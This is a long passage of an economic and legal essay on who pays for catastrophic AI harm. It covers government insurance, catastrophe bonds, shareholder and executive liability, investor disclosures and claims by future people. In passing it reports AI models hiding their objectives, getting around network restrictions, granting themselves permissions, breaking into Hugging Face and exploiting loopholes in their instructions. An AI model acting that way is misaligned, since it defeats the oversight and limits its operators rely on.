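Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure losses too large for anyone else to insure. Any developer training a model with more than a certain amount of computation would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate the harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood of each disaster in a yearly survey.

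Since nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that hasn't happened, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what the others will say. The survey then pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. Leaving out a separate reward for accurate predictions, the score for an answer is

log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

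Suppose experts predict on average that 20% of them will say the yearly chance of event B is above 0.1%, but 30% say so. Answering "above 0.1%" then scores log(30/20), or about 0.41, while the opposite answer scores log(70/80), or about −0.13. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each person can expect to score best by giving their real opinion.

The method works only if the experts expect most other experts to be honest. Developers would also save money by understating the danger, so Trout would either make the rewards for honesty much larger or ignore a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. Under the second option, a developer could still exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees. Trout would also fine developers heavily for coordinating their answers. The method can't correct a mistake that nearly all the experts share.

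He would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would raise each project's total to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million by itself, the government would add nothing. The formula therefore favours research that several companies find useful.

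In the worked example, the state would charge the developer $900 million a year for the losses from event B that the developer could not pay, or $225 million per training run if it trained four large models a year. Like the government charge described earlier, this fee would make the $200 million measure worth buying, provided the fee fell when the developer adopted the measure.

This requires the fee to reflect how careful the developer is. Trout criticises the fees nuclear operators used to pay for government cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. His own fee could have the same weakness if it depended only on the amount of computation. Experts would have to judge each company's precautions to avoid this. A fee on training also cannot reflect what the developer does with the model later, such as publishing its weights.

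For event C, the fee would work only as a tax, because no government would survive to pay anyone.

### When the state pays without charging

Governments often pay for disasters without having collected a premium. The United States already promises to cover private contractors' liability to the public, up to $16.6 billion, for nuclear accidents at Department of Energy sites. It relies on fines and criminal penalties to make the contractors careful.

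The table compares four ways of dealing with event B. In the third row, the government also lets the developer keep $50 billion so that it can stay in business.

| State help | Victims receive | Developer's expected cost per year | Taxpayers' expected cost per year | Developer saves by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $100 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| Bailout of victims | $1 trillion | $100 million | $900 million | $50 million |
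| Bailout of victims and developer | $1 trillion | $50 million | $950 million | $25 million |
| Cover with an accurate fee | $1 trillion | $1 billion | Nothing, after fees | $500 million |

Public compensation for victims does not by itself make a developer less careful, because the developer still loses everything, but rescuing the company as well does. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that public compensation could leave companies with the profits and the public with the losses. It suggests a system like the one for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers pay first, then a national fund, then other countries. Contributions from other countries would be hard to arrange on a useful scale. An existing nuclear treaty, for example, would add only about $57 million to the money available after an American accident.

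Trout doubts that people would believe a government that promised never to bail anyone out, because voters would want help for the victims and a large accident could damage the whole economy. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which only $56 billion came from deaths and damaged property. Insurers stopped covering terrorism, so airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions on their loans, and flights and major construction projects stopped.

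The pressure to rescue AI companies could be even greater. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the returns on large American shares since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If event B threatened to bankrupt all five companies in the pool, four of which had done nothing wrong, a government would find it very hard to refuse a rescue. Developers that expected a rescue would have less reason to watch each other.

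The best argument for charging a fee in advance is that taxpayers will probably bear the risk anyway. But the fees would not add up to enough to pay for event B. After ten years at $900 million a year, the government would have collected $9 billion from the developer, which is 1% of the $900 billion the government had promised, and under Trout's proposal that money would already have been spent on research. Taxpayers would still have to pay after the disaster. The fee is useful because it could make the disaster less likely.

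Trout would also include an expiry date or gradually move more of the risk back to companies. The nuclear example suggests that an expiry date may not achieve much, since Congress has renewed the authority to cover new reactors under Price-Anderson five times, most recently until the end of 2065. Trout later warned that a badly designed state guarantee would create severe moral hazard, and that new ways of pricing one, such as prediction markets, still need considerable work.

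## Making investors and executives bear the loss

A company can go bankrupt after the people who chose its risks have taken their profits. The Sackler family withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, in roughly a decade before lawsuits over addiction pushed it into bankruptcy in 2019. American bankruptcy courts can recover money a company paid its owners while it was insolvent or trying to escape its creditors, usually going back two to four years. They generally can't recover profits owners took while the company was healthy, and the developer in the worked example could look healthy until event B happened.

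### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers have mostly used these bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that frontier developers issue them too, either by choice or because a regulator requires it.

The developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond. The investors' money, called the collateral, would stay in that entity in safe assets, so it would still be there if the developer went bankrupt. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined event (the trigger) occurred, the entity would release some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. The coupon, as a share of the collateral, would be

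L + m × L

where L is the loss investors expect in an average year and m is a multiple that rewards them for taking the risk. The multiple has usually been between 2 and 5 for past catastrophe bonds, and higher for risks that are hard to model. AI Frontiers assumes an L of 2% and an m of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%.

Safer developers would pay a lower coupon. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would rate each company's safety practices, much as a credit rating measures the risk of lending to it, and a worse rating would add a surcharge. Developers would have to publish information about their risks and accept outside audits.

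If five developers each paid about $10 million a year in coupons, the payments would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Collateral of $500 million would cover only a quarter of the losses from event A and 0.05% of those from event B.

Suppose instead that the developer in the worked example issued a $10 billion bond that paid out only after event B. The expected loss would be 0.1% of the collateral, or $10 million a year, and the coupon would be $50 million to $70 million. Victims would receive $110 billion instead of $100 billion, the same as under the compulsory insurance policy of that size, though the money would be set aside in advance.

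The bond would do little for safety. The $200 million measure that halves the chance of B saves the developer $50 million a year in expected damages. To be worth buying, it would also have to cut the coupon by $150 million a year, which is more than the whole coupon. With an m of 5, the developer would need about $50 billion of collateral before halving the risk saved it enough to justify the measure. The world's catastrophe bonds were together worth only somewhat more than that in 2025.

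The result would be different if investors demanded a coupon of 10% to 14%, which would come to at least $1 billion a year. The measure would then be worth buying if it improved the developer's safety rating enough to cut the coupon by 1.5 percentage points. So a bond this size could influence the developer mainly because investors charged far more than the risk justified, and only if the measure counted towards the index.

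### Bonds for the systems of today

A similar proposal is for "AI risk bonds", which would pay for unpredictable misbehaviour by current systems, such as exploiting loopholes in their instructions or repeatedly giving false answers where accuracy matters. It does not address extreme catastrophes. Each developer would write its own trigger. Supporters argue that no regulator could list every kind of failure in advance, and that investors would demand a higher return from a developer whose trigger was badly written.

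They support the proposal with a simple model. An investor can put a dollar in a safe asset and get back r, or buy the bond and get back R unless the trigger occurs, in which case she loses everything. If P is the chance of the trigger and a is her dislike of risk, competition among investors sets R so that

(1 − P) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Suppose a is 1 and the safe asset returns $1.04. The investor would want about $1.06 from a bond with a 1% chance of paying out to victims, and about $1.08 from one with a 2% chance. In the model, P falls if investors expect the system to do more good on average. P also falls if they become more certain about the system's effects, so a developer would gain by explaining how its system works.

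But the model also shows a serious problem with letting developers write the trigger. A developer could halve P either by making its system safer or by writing a trigger that paid victims half as often, and investors would accept the same lower return in both cases. Investors might refuse to buy a bond with a vague trigger, but they have good reason to prefer a narrow one. Victims would want a broad trigger, but they have no part in the sale. A regulator would therefore have to set at least a minimum standard for triggers, even if developers know more about their systems.

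### Triggers, data and investors' judgement

AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger for payment. The first is a court's award of damages, which is accurate but could take years. The second is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, which is faster but might not match the harm. The third is total losses across the industry, which would avoid arguments about whose system was at fault but would make each developer less careful. A combination might work best, with a measurable event moving the money into escrow and a court later confirming liability.

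The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017, show that a measurable trigger can be a poor match for a disaster. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing, partly because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. They paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. Outbreaks are easier to count than AI failures. OpenAI's agents might have met a trigger based on unauthorised access when they broke into Hugging Face, although the known harm was small.

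Investors in hurricane bonds can study a century of storms, but frontier AI has no such record, so AI Frontiers' assumed expected loss of 2% a year is a guess. It is 20 times the expected loss on the $10 billion bond in the example. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody would buy a bond at a plausible price, that would be a sign that AI is more dangerous than developers assume. Buyers could equally have disliked the trigger, or not wanted a bond that would lose money just as their technology shares collapsed.

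Both proposals rely on outside experts to judge developers for investors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies paid by bond issuers gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Supporters of AI risk bonds would have a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, forbid them to sell advice to the companies they audit, and check some of their work at random. These are sensible protections against bias, but they wouldn't help if honest auditors didn't know how to recognise a dangerous model. The supporters accept that auditors can only judge how well a developer manages its risks.

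The bond's investors would lose money after a disaster, even though they didn't choose to build the system. The developer's shareholders, who profited from that choice, would still lose only what they had invested.

### Making shareholders pay more than they invested

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should pay the damages their company can't. Each would pay in proportion to their holding, so someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall. This is much milder than making each shareholder liable for the whole debt. When the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878, shareholders who could pay had to cover for those who couldn't, and most of its roughly 1,800 shareholders were ruined.

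Hansmann and Kraakman would apply their rule only to harm done to people like accident victims, not to debts owed to lenders and suppliers, who can protect themselves by charging more or refusing to deal with a risky company. Hansmann and Kraakman would also hold liable whoever owned shares when managers first learned that large claims were likely, so that shareholders could not escape by selling at the last moment. Someone who had sold years earlier would owe nothing, but would have received a lower price if buyers understood the risk.

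In the worked example, the developer is again worth $300 billion, of which a court could reach $100 billion. The table compares limited liability with Hansmann and Kraakman's rule and with double liability, under which shareholders would owe up to the value of their shares a second time.

| Rule | Victims of event B receive | Shareholders' expected loss from B per year | They save by halving the risk |
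|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $100 billion | $300 million | $150 million |
| Double liability, half collected | $250 billion | $450 million | $225 million |
| Double liability, all collected | $400 billion | $600 million | $300 million |
| Proportional liability, all collected | $1 trillion | $1.2 billion | $600 million |

Every version of extended liability in the table would make the $200 million measure worth buying. Proportional liability would also give the developer's owners a reason to reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, because they would then owe $100 billion instead of $900 billion.

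Collecting the money would be hard. Shareholders would owe $3 for every $1 of shares, and many ordinary people own shares through pension funds. Janet Cooper Alexander, another law professor, objected that state courts often have no power over shareholders who live elsewhere, so victims would need a federal law. Joseph Grundfest argued that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom courts couldn't reach, such as foreign funds or firms with few assets. Other people could get the same returns through derivatives (contracts that follow a share's price) without owning shares.

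These objections are serious, but history suggests that extended liability is at least possible. Shareholders of California companies were proportionally liable for company debts until 1931, and investors traded American Express shares even though they carried unlimited liability until 1965. However, neither system had to collect anything close to $900 billion.

American banks offer better evidence. From 1863, shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Those who sold in the 60 days before the failure could still have to pay if the buyer couldn't. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found in 1992 that receivers collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Felipe Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state banks in neighbouring states during the Great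 Depression. Banks without extra shareholder liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble.

Congress began to abolish double liability for national banks in 1933, after thousands of failures and as it introduced deposit insurance. The extra liability had reduced risk even though shareholders often didn't pay in full, which is encouraging for applying a similar rule to AI developers. But many of those banks were small, with shareholders who lived nearby or ran them. An index fund that owns a little of every large company has much less reason to find out how one developer tests its models.

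Public shareholders may also have little power over the developer. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders received a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that neither the founders' special share nor the trust's shares carry any right to profits. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports the company's warning that voting shareholders may struggle to replace directors and managers.

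Extended liability would still affect such a company somewhat, because investors would pay less for its shares, making it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing, so it has good reason to care about its share price. Extended liability would also affect a few very large investors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the stakes of Amazon and Google at more than $100 billion each at the listing price. Both are easy to sue and could afford experts to inspect Anthropic's safety work. But if they had to pay for its accidents without gaining more control over it, they might sell their shares.

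### Victims' place in the queue

In a bankruptcy, shareholders receive nothing until creditors have been paid in full. American law puts secured lenders first, up to the value of the assets pledged to them. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, along with some wages and taxes. Accident victims then share what is left with other unsecured creditors, such as suppliers. A lender can respond to the risk of not being repaid by asking for collateral or more interest. An accident victim is an involuntary creditor, someone who is owed money without having agreed to that risk.

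In the worked example so far, victims could take the developer's whole $100 billion. Suppose the developer had pledged $40 billion of that to lenders and owed suppliers another $200 billion. After event B, the lenders would take their $40 billion. Victims' claims of $1 trillion would be five sixths of what the developer still owed, so victims would receive $50 billion of the remaining $60 billion, and suppliers would receive $10 billion. If the law put victims first, they would receive the full $100 billion.

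Frontier developers have very large commitments to other creditors. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, but had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes one arrangement in which the interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. A healthy company can meet such commitments from future revenue, but after an event B the suppliers might claim a large part of the remaining money.

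Putting victims first would also give lenders a reason to watch the developer. They could, for instance, refuse to lend without an independent safety audit. In the example, lenders and suppliers would lose another $50 billion after event B, so their expected losses would rise by $50 million a year. If they passed on that cost accurately, halving the chance of B would save the developer $25 million a year in interest and prices, far too little to pay for the $200 million measure. The effect on interest rates might also be hard to notice. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that some of Anthropic's lower-ranking debt appeared to yield about 8.5% a year, and a 0.1% chance of losing everything would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to that.

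The usual argument for paying secured lenders first is that it makes borrowing cheaper, because they don't need to investigate what else a company might owe. But some lenders already do without this protection. American law puts people injured by a ship ahead of the bank that holds the ship's mortgage, and banks still lend to shipowners. In 2019, Canada's Supreme Court required a bankrupt oil company to use its assets to clean up old wells before paying its secured lender.

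Developers could partly avoid a victims-first rule by renting their chips. If a developer went bankrupt, the chips' owner could take them back, and victims would have no claim to them. Anthropic already rents much of its computing power for ordinary business reasons. The rule therefore helps victims most when the developer has a lot of money or property of its own. It would also help only people who could file claims, although courts in asbestos bankruptcies have appointed representatives for people who were not yet ill.

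### Executives and directors

Executives can be personally liable if they commit or direct a wrongful act, but holding a senior post isn't enough. A victim of event B would have to show what a particular person did wrong, which is usually harder than showing that the company was careless. Even a founder worth $20 billion could pay only 2% of the damages.

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company's most serious risks. Boeing's directors settled such a case in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing, not to the families. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, also lets companies excuse their directors from paying them damages for carelessness, and lets companies cover the legal costs of directors and executives who acted in good faith. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black,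 Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything themselves.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated purpose of benefiting humanity. This requirement gives potential victims no right to sue. Under Delaware law, it creates no duty to the people affected, and only shareholders with large enough holdings can ask a court to enforce it. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would not consider shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. That commitment is stronger than a duty to balance, but it depends on an official being willing to enforce it.

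Insurance for directors and officers might make them more careful if its price rose with the company's risk. The price may be rising. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) lists higher costs for this insurance among Anthropic's disclosures. But the company, not the executives, normally pays the premium. A law could bar companies and insurers from covering executives who recklessly caused a catastrophe. If the ban also applied to ordinary mistakes, careful people might refuse to serve as directors, and the most reckless candidates would be the least deterred.

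Some good evidence suggests that personal liability makes bankers more careful. In nineteenth-century New England, bank managers could lose their own wealth if their bank failed. New laws then protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, found that banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest when the wife was relatively rich. The managers otherwise did the same job under the same banking rules, so the comparison is unusually clean. However, they were personally responsible for small banks, whereas hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model.

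### Taking back earlier pay

A clawback makes executives return money they have already received. It differs from deferred pay, which the company holds back for some years and can cancel. British regulators require large banks to be able to reclaim senior managers' bonuses for at least seven years.

Bankers' pay before the 2008 crisis shows why making executives bear losses could matter. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion, before both firms collapsed. The executives also lost a great deal on the shares they had kept, and a study by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had stronger financial ties to shareholders did no better in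 the crisis. This suggests that making executives hold more shares isn't enough, since shareholders can also gain from too much risk.

Paying executives partly in debt may work better. If a company owes its chief executive a pension or deferred salary that she would lose in a bankruptcy, she gains little from a gamble that makes the shares more valuable. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that American banks were less likely to default during the crisis if their chief executives had held more of this kind of pay, relative to their shares, before it. Banks that were already cautious may have chosen to pay people this way, so the pay may not explain the whole difference.

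In the worked example, suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the developer, a stake worth $300 million, and sold other shares years ago for $200 million. The measure costing $200 million a year would halve the chance of event B, which would reduce her expected loss on the shares she still owns by $150,000 a year. Her share of its cost would be $200,000 a year, so she would oppose it if she cared only about money. If a clawback also made her return the proceeds of her earlier sale after event B, the measure would reduce her expected loss by another $100,000 a year, and she would support it. The clawback is useful because it can change her decision, though $200 million would cover only a tiny fraction of victims' losses.

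It would have to apply long after she left and cover money she made by selling shares to other investors, which ordinary bonus clawbacks often exclude. Anthropic's co-founders each sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) points out that a later fall in the share price won't affect that money. The sales were lawful and disclosed, and they were a small part of the founders' wealth, most of which still depends on the company. The founders can't sell the rest for up to a year, but that restriction protects the share price from a rush of sales and would expire long before most disasters.

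The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, worth about $112 billion. They could change their minds, as the title of *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) indicates. If they keep the pledge, much of the loss from a collapse in the share price would fall on charities. Founders who care about those charities might still worry about that loss, but a rule that relies on executives losing their personal fortunes would have less effect on people who plan to give most of theirs away.

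### What developers tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus for this, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which also develops AI. OpenAI has issued no comparable prospectus. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that the company would not list its shares that year.

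Anthropic acknowledges that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people within the company share this concern. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports further warnings that its models could act harmfully without human intervention and have become better at hiding their objectives. The company also says that it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, and that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic accident and the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* adds that Anthropic has seen models get around network restrictions and give themselves permissions they did not have.

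The legal purpose of these admissions is to protect investors and the company. An investor who was told about a risk can hardly claim later that the company concealed it. Thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what it would be willing to sacrifice for safety. Much of the prospectus does treat accidents as a threat to the company's business, through lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its reputation.

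The disclosures could still help victims in court. After an accident, victims could use the prospectus to show that the company had foreseen that kind of accident, and its directors would find it harder to argue that nobody had warned them. A company might respond by making its warnings so long and general that they proved very little. Regulators could prevent this by requiring more specific facts, such as how often models had escaped their restrictions and how much insurance the company held against the resulting harm.

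Anthropic has set up a board committee on safety and risk. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Such a committee can ask questions that scattered shareholders can't. It would also create a record of what directors knew, which could help shareholders sue them if they ignored a serious warning.

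Share prices can reflect warnings about event A and, to a lesser extent, event B, but hardly event C. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who believed him might save less, but would have no financial reason to prefer another company's shares, because those would also be worthless in that case.

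## Why future people cannot sue

Shareholders and executives can respond to losses they might suffer themselves, but people who aren't born yet can't. In a May 2026 lecture on the economics of human extinction, Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, pointed out that future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages over the risk of extinction (Australian Treasury, *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania*, 2026). They also can't pay anyone alive today to protect them, so their interests count only if living people choose to care about them.

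Leigh calls this an intergenerational externality. It helps explain why people do too little to prevent extinction. If M is the effort someone puts into prevention, then

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

where MSB is what a little more effort is worth to society and MPB is what it is worth to whoever makes it. Part of the gap consists of benefits to other living people, which damages, premiums and fees could make a developer take into account. The rest consists of benefits to people not yet born.

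Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of event C. At $10 million per life, it would be worth $4 trillion a year to people alive today, but it would save the developer nothing in damages. Counting later generations would increase the precaution's value without changing what the developer saves.

Leigh gives other reasons for the gap that don't depend on how much people care about the future. Prevention in one country protects every country, so each would rather let the others pay. Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters.

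Humanity would survive event B, but suppose the economy took 60 years to recover. People born in those years would be poorer as a result, and as adults they could hire lawyers. After event C, no one would be born to live in worse conditions or to complain about them.

### Suing for something that happened before birth

Some philosophers think people who don't exist yet can't have rights. Project Syndicate's *The Myth of Inter-generational Justice* argues that unborn people can't have anything, including rights, though it accepts moral limits on policies that affect them. Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives a good reason to doubt that this matters much. Someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, even though the child did not exist when he left it.

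A person can sometimes sue over an act that came before her conception, but judges may refuse claims after a generation or two. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), the Supreme Court of Illinois let a girl sue over a careless blood transfusion that her mother had received several years before the girl was conceived. But in 1991, New York's highest court refused to let a girl sue the makers of a drug that her grandmother had taken, partly because it wanted to keep liability within manageable limits.

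Deadlines are a greater obstacle. American states usually give an injured person a few years to sue, often starting when she discovers the injury. Many also end a manufacturer's liability a fixed number of years after it sells a product, even if the product has not hurt anyone yet. Under the European Union's revised product liability directive, claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Someone hurt in 2070 by a system released in 2027 would be too late to sue.

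The developer might also have closed by then. In Delaware, people can generally sue a company for three years after it dissolves. If the company follows a court-supervised procedure, it has to set aside money for claims likely to arise within five years of dissolving, or up to ten if the judge extends the period, and the rest goes to shareholders. Asbestos bankruptcies are a partial exception because they reserved money for people who were not yet ill, but most of those people were alive and had already breathed in the dust.

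A legislature could extend these deadlines or appoint someone to claim on future people's behalf. But the claimant would still have to show that the developer had left those people worse off.

### The non-identity problem

Parfit compares two decisions that each lead to a leak of nuclear waste 200 years later, killing and injuring thousands of people. In one, a lazy technician doesn't check a tank. In the other, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it will make life slightly better for the next 200 years.

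The technician's choice makes no difference to who is born before the leak, so his victims would have been better off if he had checked the tank. The energy policy does affect who is born, because it changes people's jobs and daily lives, so they meet different partners or have children at different times. A child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm and be a different person. Parfit suggests that even the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television broadcasts an hour early, changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.

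These changes spread until nobody alive would have been born under the safer policy. McMahan (2021) thinks that large changes in energy and social policy would change which people are born, so that within about 100 years most people would be different individuals. The victims therefore owe their existence to the policy that caused the leak. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

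A developer that skips a check on one of its servers is like the technician, but a decision to release a model that hundreds of millions of people will use is more like the energy policy. If the release led to event B a century later, hardly any of the victims would have existed if the developer had waited. Event B would also change who was born afterwards, so a woman born in a ruined city ten years later would almost certainly not exist without it.

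This problem is legal as well as philosophical. Compensatory damages are meant to put victims in the position they would have been in without the wrong, but without it this woman would not have existed. Courts have faced the same difficulty when a child with a serious genetic disorder sues a doctor who failed to warn the parents about the risk. If warned, the parents would probably have had a different child or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports that most courts have rejected these claims.

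The non-identity problem doesn't affect anyone already alive when the developer makes its decision. If event B happened next year, nearly all its victims would have been better off without it. The problem therefore matters most for damage that lasts for generations and for disasters far in the future.

### Replies to the problem

Parfit thinks an act like the risky policy can be wrong even if it has no victim. He asks readers to choose between two medical programmes, each of which would reduce the number of children born with the same disability by 1,000 a year. One would treat women during pregnancy, so the same children would be born healthy. The other would advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so different, healthy children would be born. Only the first programme would make any particular child better off, but Parfit thinks the two are equally worthwhile.

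Many people disagree with Parfit. *Human Rights, Harm, and Climate Change Mitigation* (2016) describes the common belief that an act is wrong only if someone could complain about it on her own behalf. But even if Parfit is right, his argument doesn't help anyone sue, because a lawsuit requires a plaintiff who was wronged. It better supports safety rules and taxes, which a government can impose without identifying a victim.

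Other philosophers argue that an act can violate someone's rights without making her worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the child would not exist. It still seems obvious that the couple wronged the child, and a natural explanation is that everyone has a right not to be a slave.

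Düwell and Bos, in a chapter of *Towards the Ethics of a Green Future* (2018), distinguish the theory that rights protect a person's basic interests, such as staying alive and having some security, from the theory that rights protect her control over her own life. Future people will need clean air and a fairly stable climate to meet their basic interests and to control their lives, so either theory could support a right to these things.

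An objection is that the couple could not have given this particular child a better life, so they can't have owed her one. Defenders of rights can answer that the couple had a duty not to create someone whose rights they knew would be violated. This is fairly convincing, but a court would still need a way to calculate damages. It could compare the child's life with a minimum standard rather than with the life she would otherwise have had. Courts can already award money for some violations without proof of loss, as under American copyright law.

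Another reply to the non-identity problem appeals to probability. Before a developer releases a model, any particular future person is extremely unlikely ever to exist, whether or not the release goes ahead. The release may not raise her chance of existing, but it makes her life worse on average if she is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply works for only some non-identity cases. It fits negligence law quite well because courts judge care by what a company could foresee, but it fits damages less well because everyone knows by the time of the trial that the victim exists.

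The philosopher Anca Gheaus avoids the problem by starting with children already alive. Most people want to be able to raise children, and she argues that adults owe today's children the means to do so. Those children's children will need the same opportunity, so each generation must leave enough for indefinitely many later ones. The duty is always owed to a living person, who could in principle sue. But it protects distant generations only indirectly, and a court would have to accept that a child has a right to conditions that will matter mostly after her death.

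### Narveson's objection

The philosopher Jan Narveson argues in *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations* that living people owe future people nothing. In his view, many duties come from agreements and exchanges, and nobody can make an agreement with someone who doesn't exist. He considers most people's wish for humanity to flourish a matter of sentiment. He thinks others may praise or recommend helping distant generations, but governments may not force people to do it.

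But Narveson argues that someone who proposes to harm future people also harms the living people who care about them, and that it isn't obvious why that person should get their way. He also expects parents in each generation to look after their children.

His second argument is that future people will know far more than we do and can solve most problems better. He thinks people today should do nothing about a danger if it would take centuries to make the planet uninhabitable and the world changes little from year to year. This is a weak argument about climate change, which is already doing damage and becomes harder to stop as emissions build up. It doesn't apply to event C at all, because extinction could happen quickly and would leave no later generation to repair it.

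### Whether extinction wrongs people who never live

Extinction would plainly wrong the people it killed. The dispute is about everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

Narveson, in *Population and Having Children Now*, argues that creating a person gives her nothing, because nobody exists yet to receive anything, so failing to create her takes nothing away. He still thinks it is normally good that people with good lives exist, but this doesn't justify forcing anyone to have children. On a strict version of this view, extinction is terrible only because of what it does to people already alive.

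Leigh favours the opposing view, that extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. He finds it hard to believe that these lives have no moral value. He notes that roughly 100 billion people have lived so far and that trillions more could live if humanity survives. Counting all these lives equally would make the expected cost of event C far larger than the $8 trillion a year for living people alone.

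This view has its own difficulty. If extra lives always add value, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and philosophers still disagree about how to avoid it. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit asks whether it would be better in itself if more people with worthwhile lives existed. Some people say no, others say yes, and others have no view.

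Whichever side of this dispute is right, there is no plaintiff. Even if the missing lives would have been enormously valuable, no particular person has lost one. The answer could still affect how much a government charges a developer for the risk of extinction.

### What a loss in 100 years is worth today

Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits that come later, which is called discounting. If H is a harm that will happen in 100 years and r is the yearly discount rate, its value today is

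H ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰⁰

The table applies this to $1 trillion of harm. The last column shows what halving a 0.1% chance of that harm would be worth today.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years | Value today of halving a 0.1% chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $185 million |
| 3% | $52 billion | $26 million |
| 5% | $7.6 billion | $3.8 million |

A $20 million precaution would be worth buying at a discount rate of 1% or 3%, but not at 5%. A company might well use 10%, which makes the full $1 trillion worth only $73 million today. So even a developer that was certain to exist in 100 years and to pay every victim in full would have little financial reason to prevent the harm.

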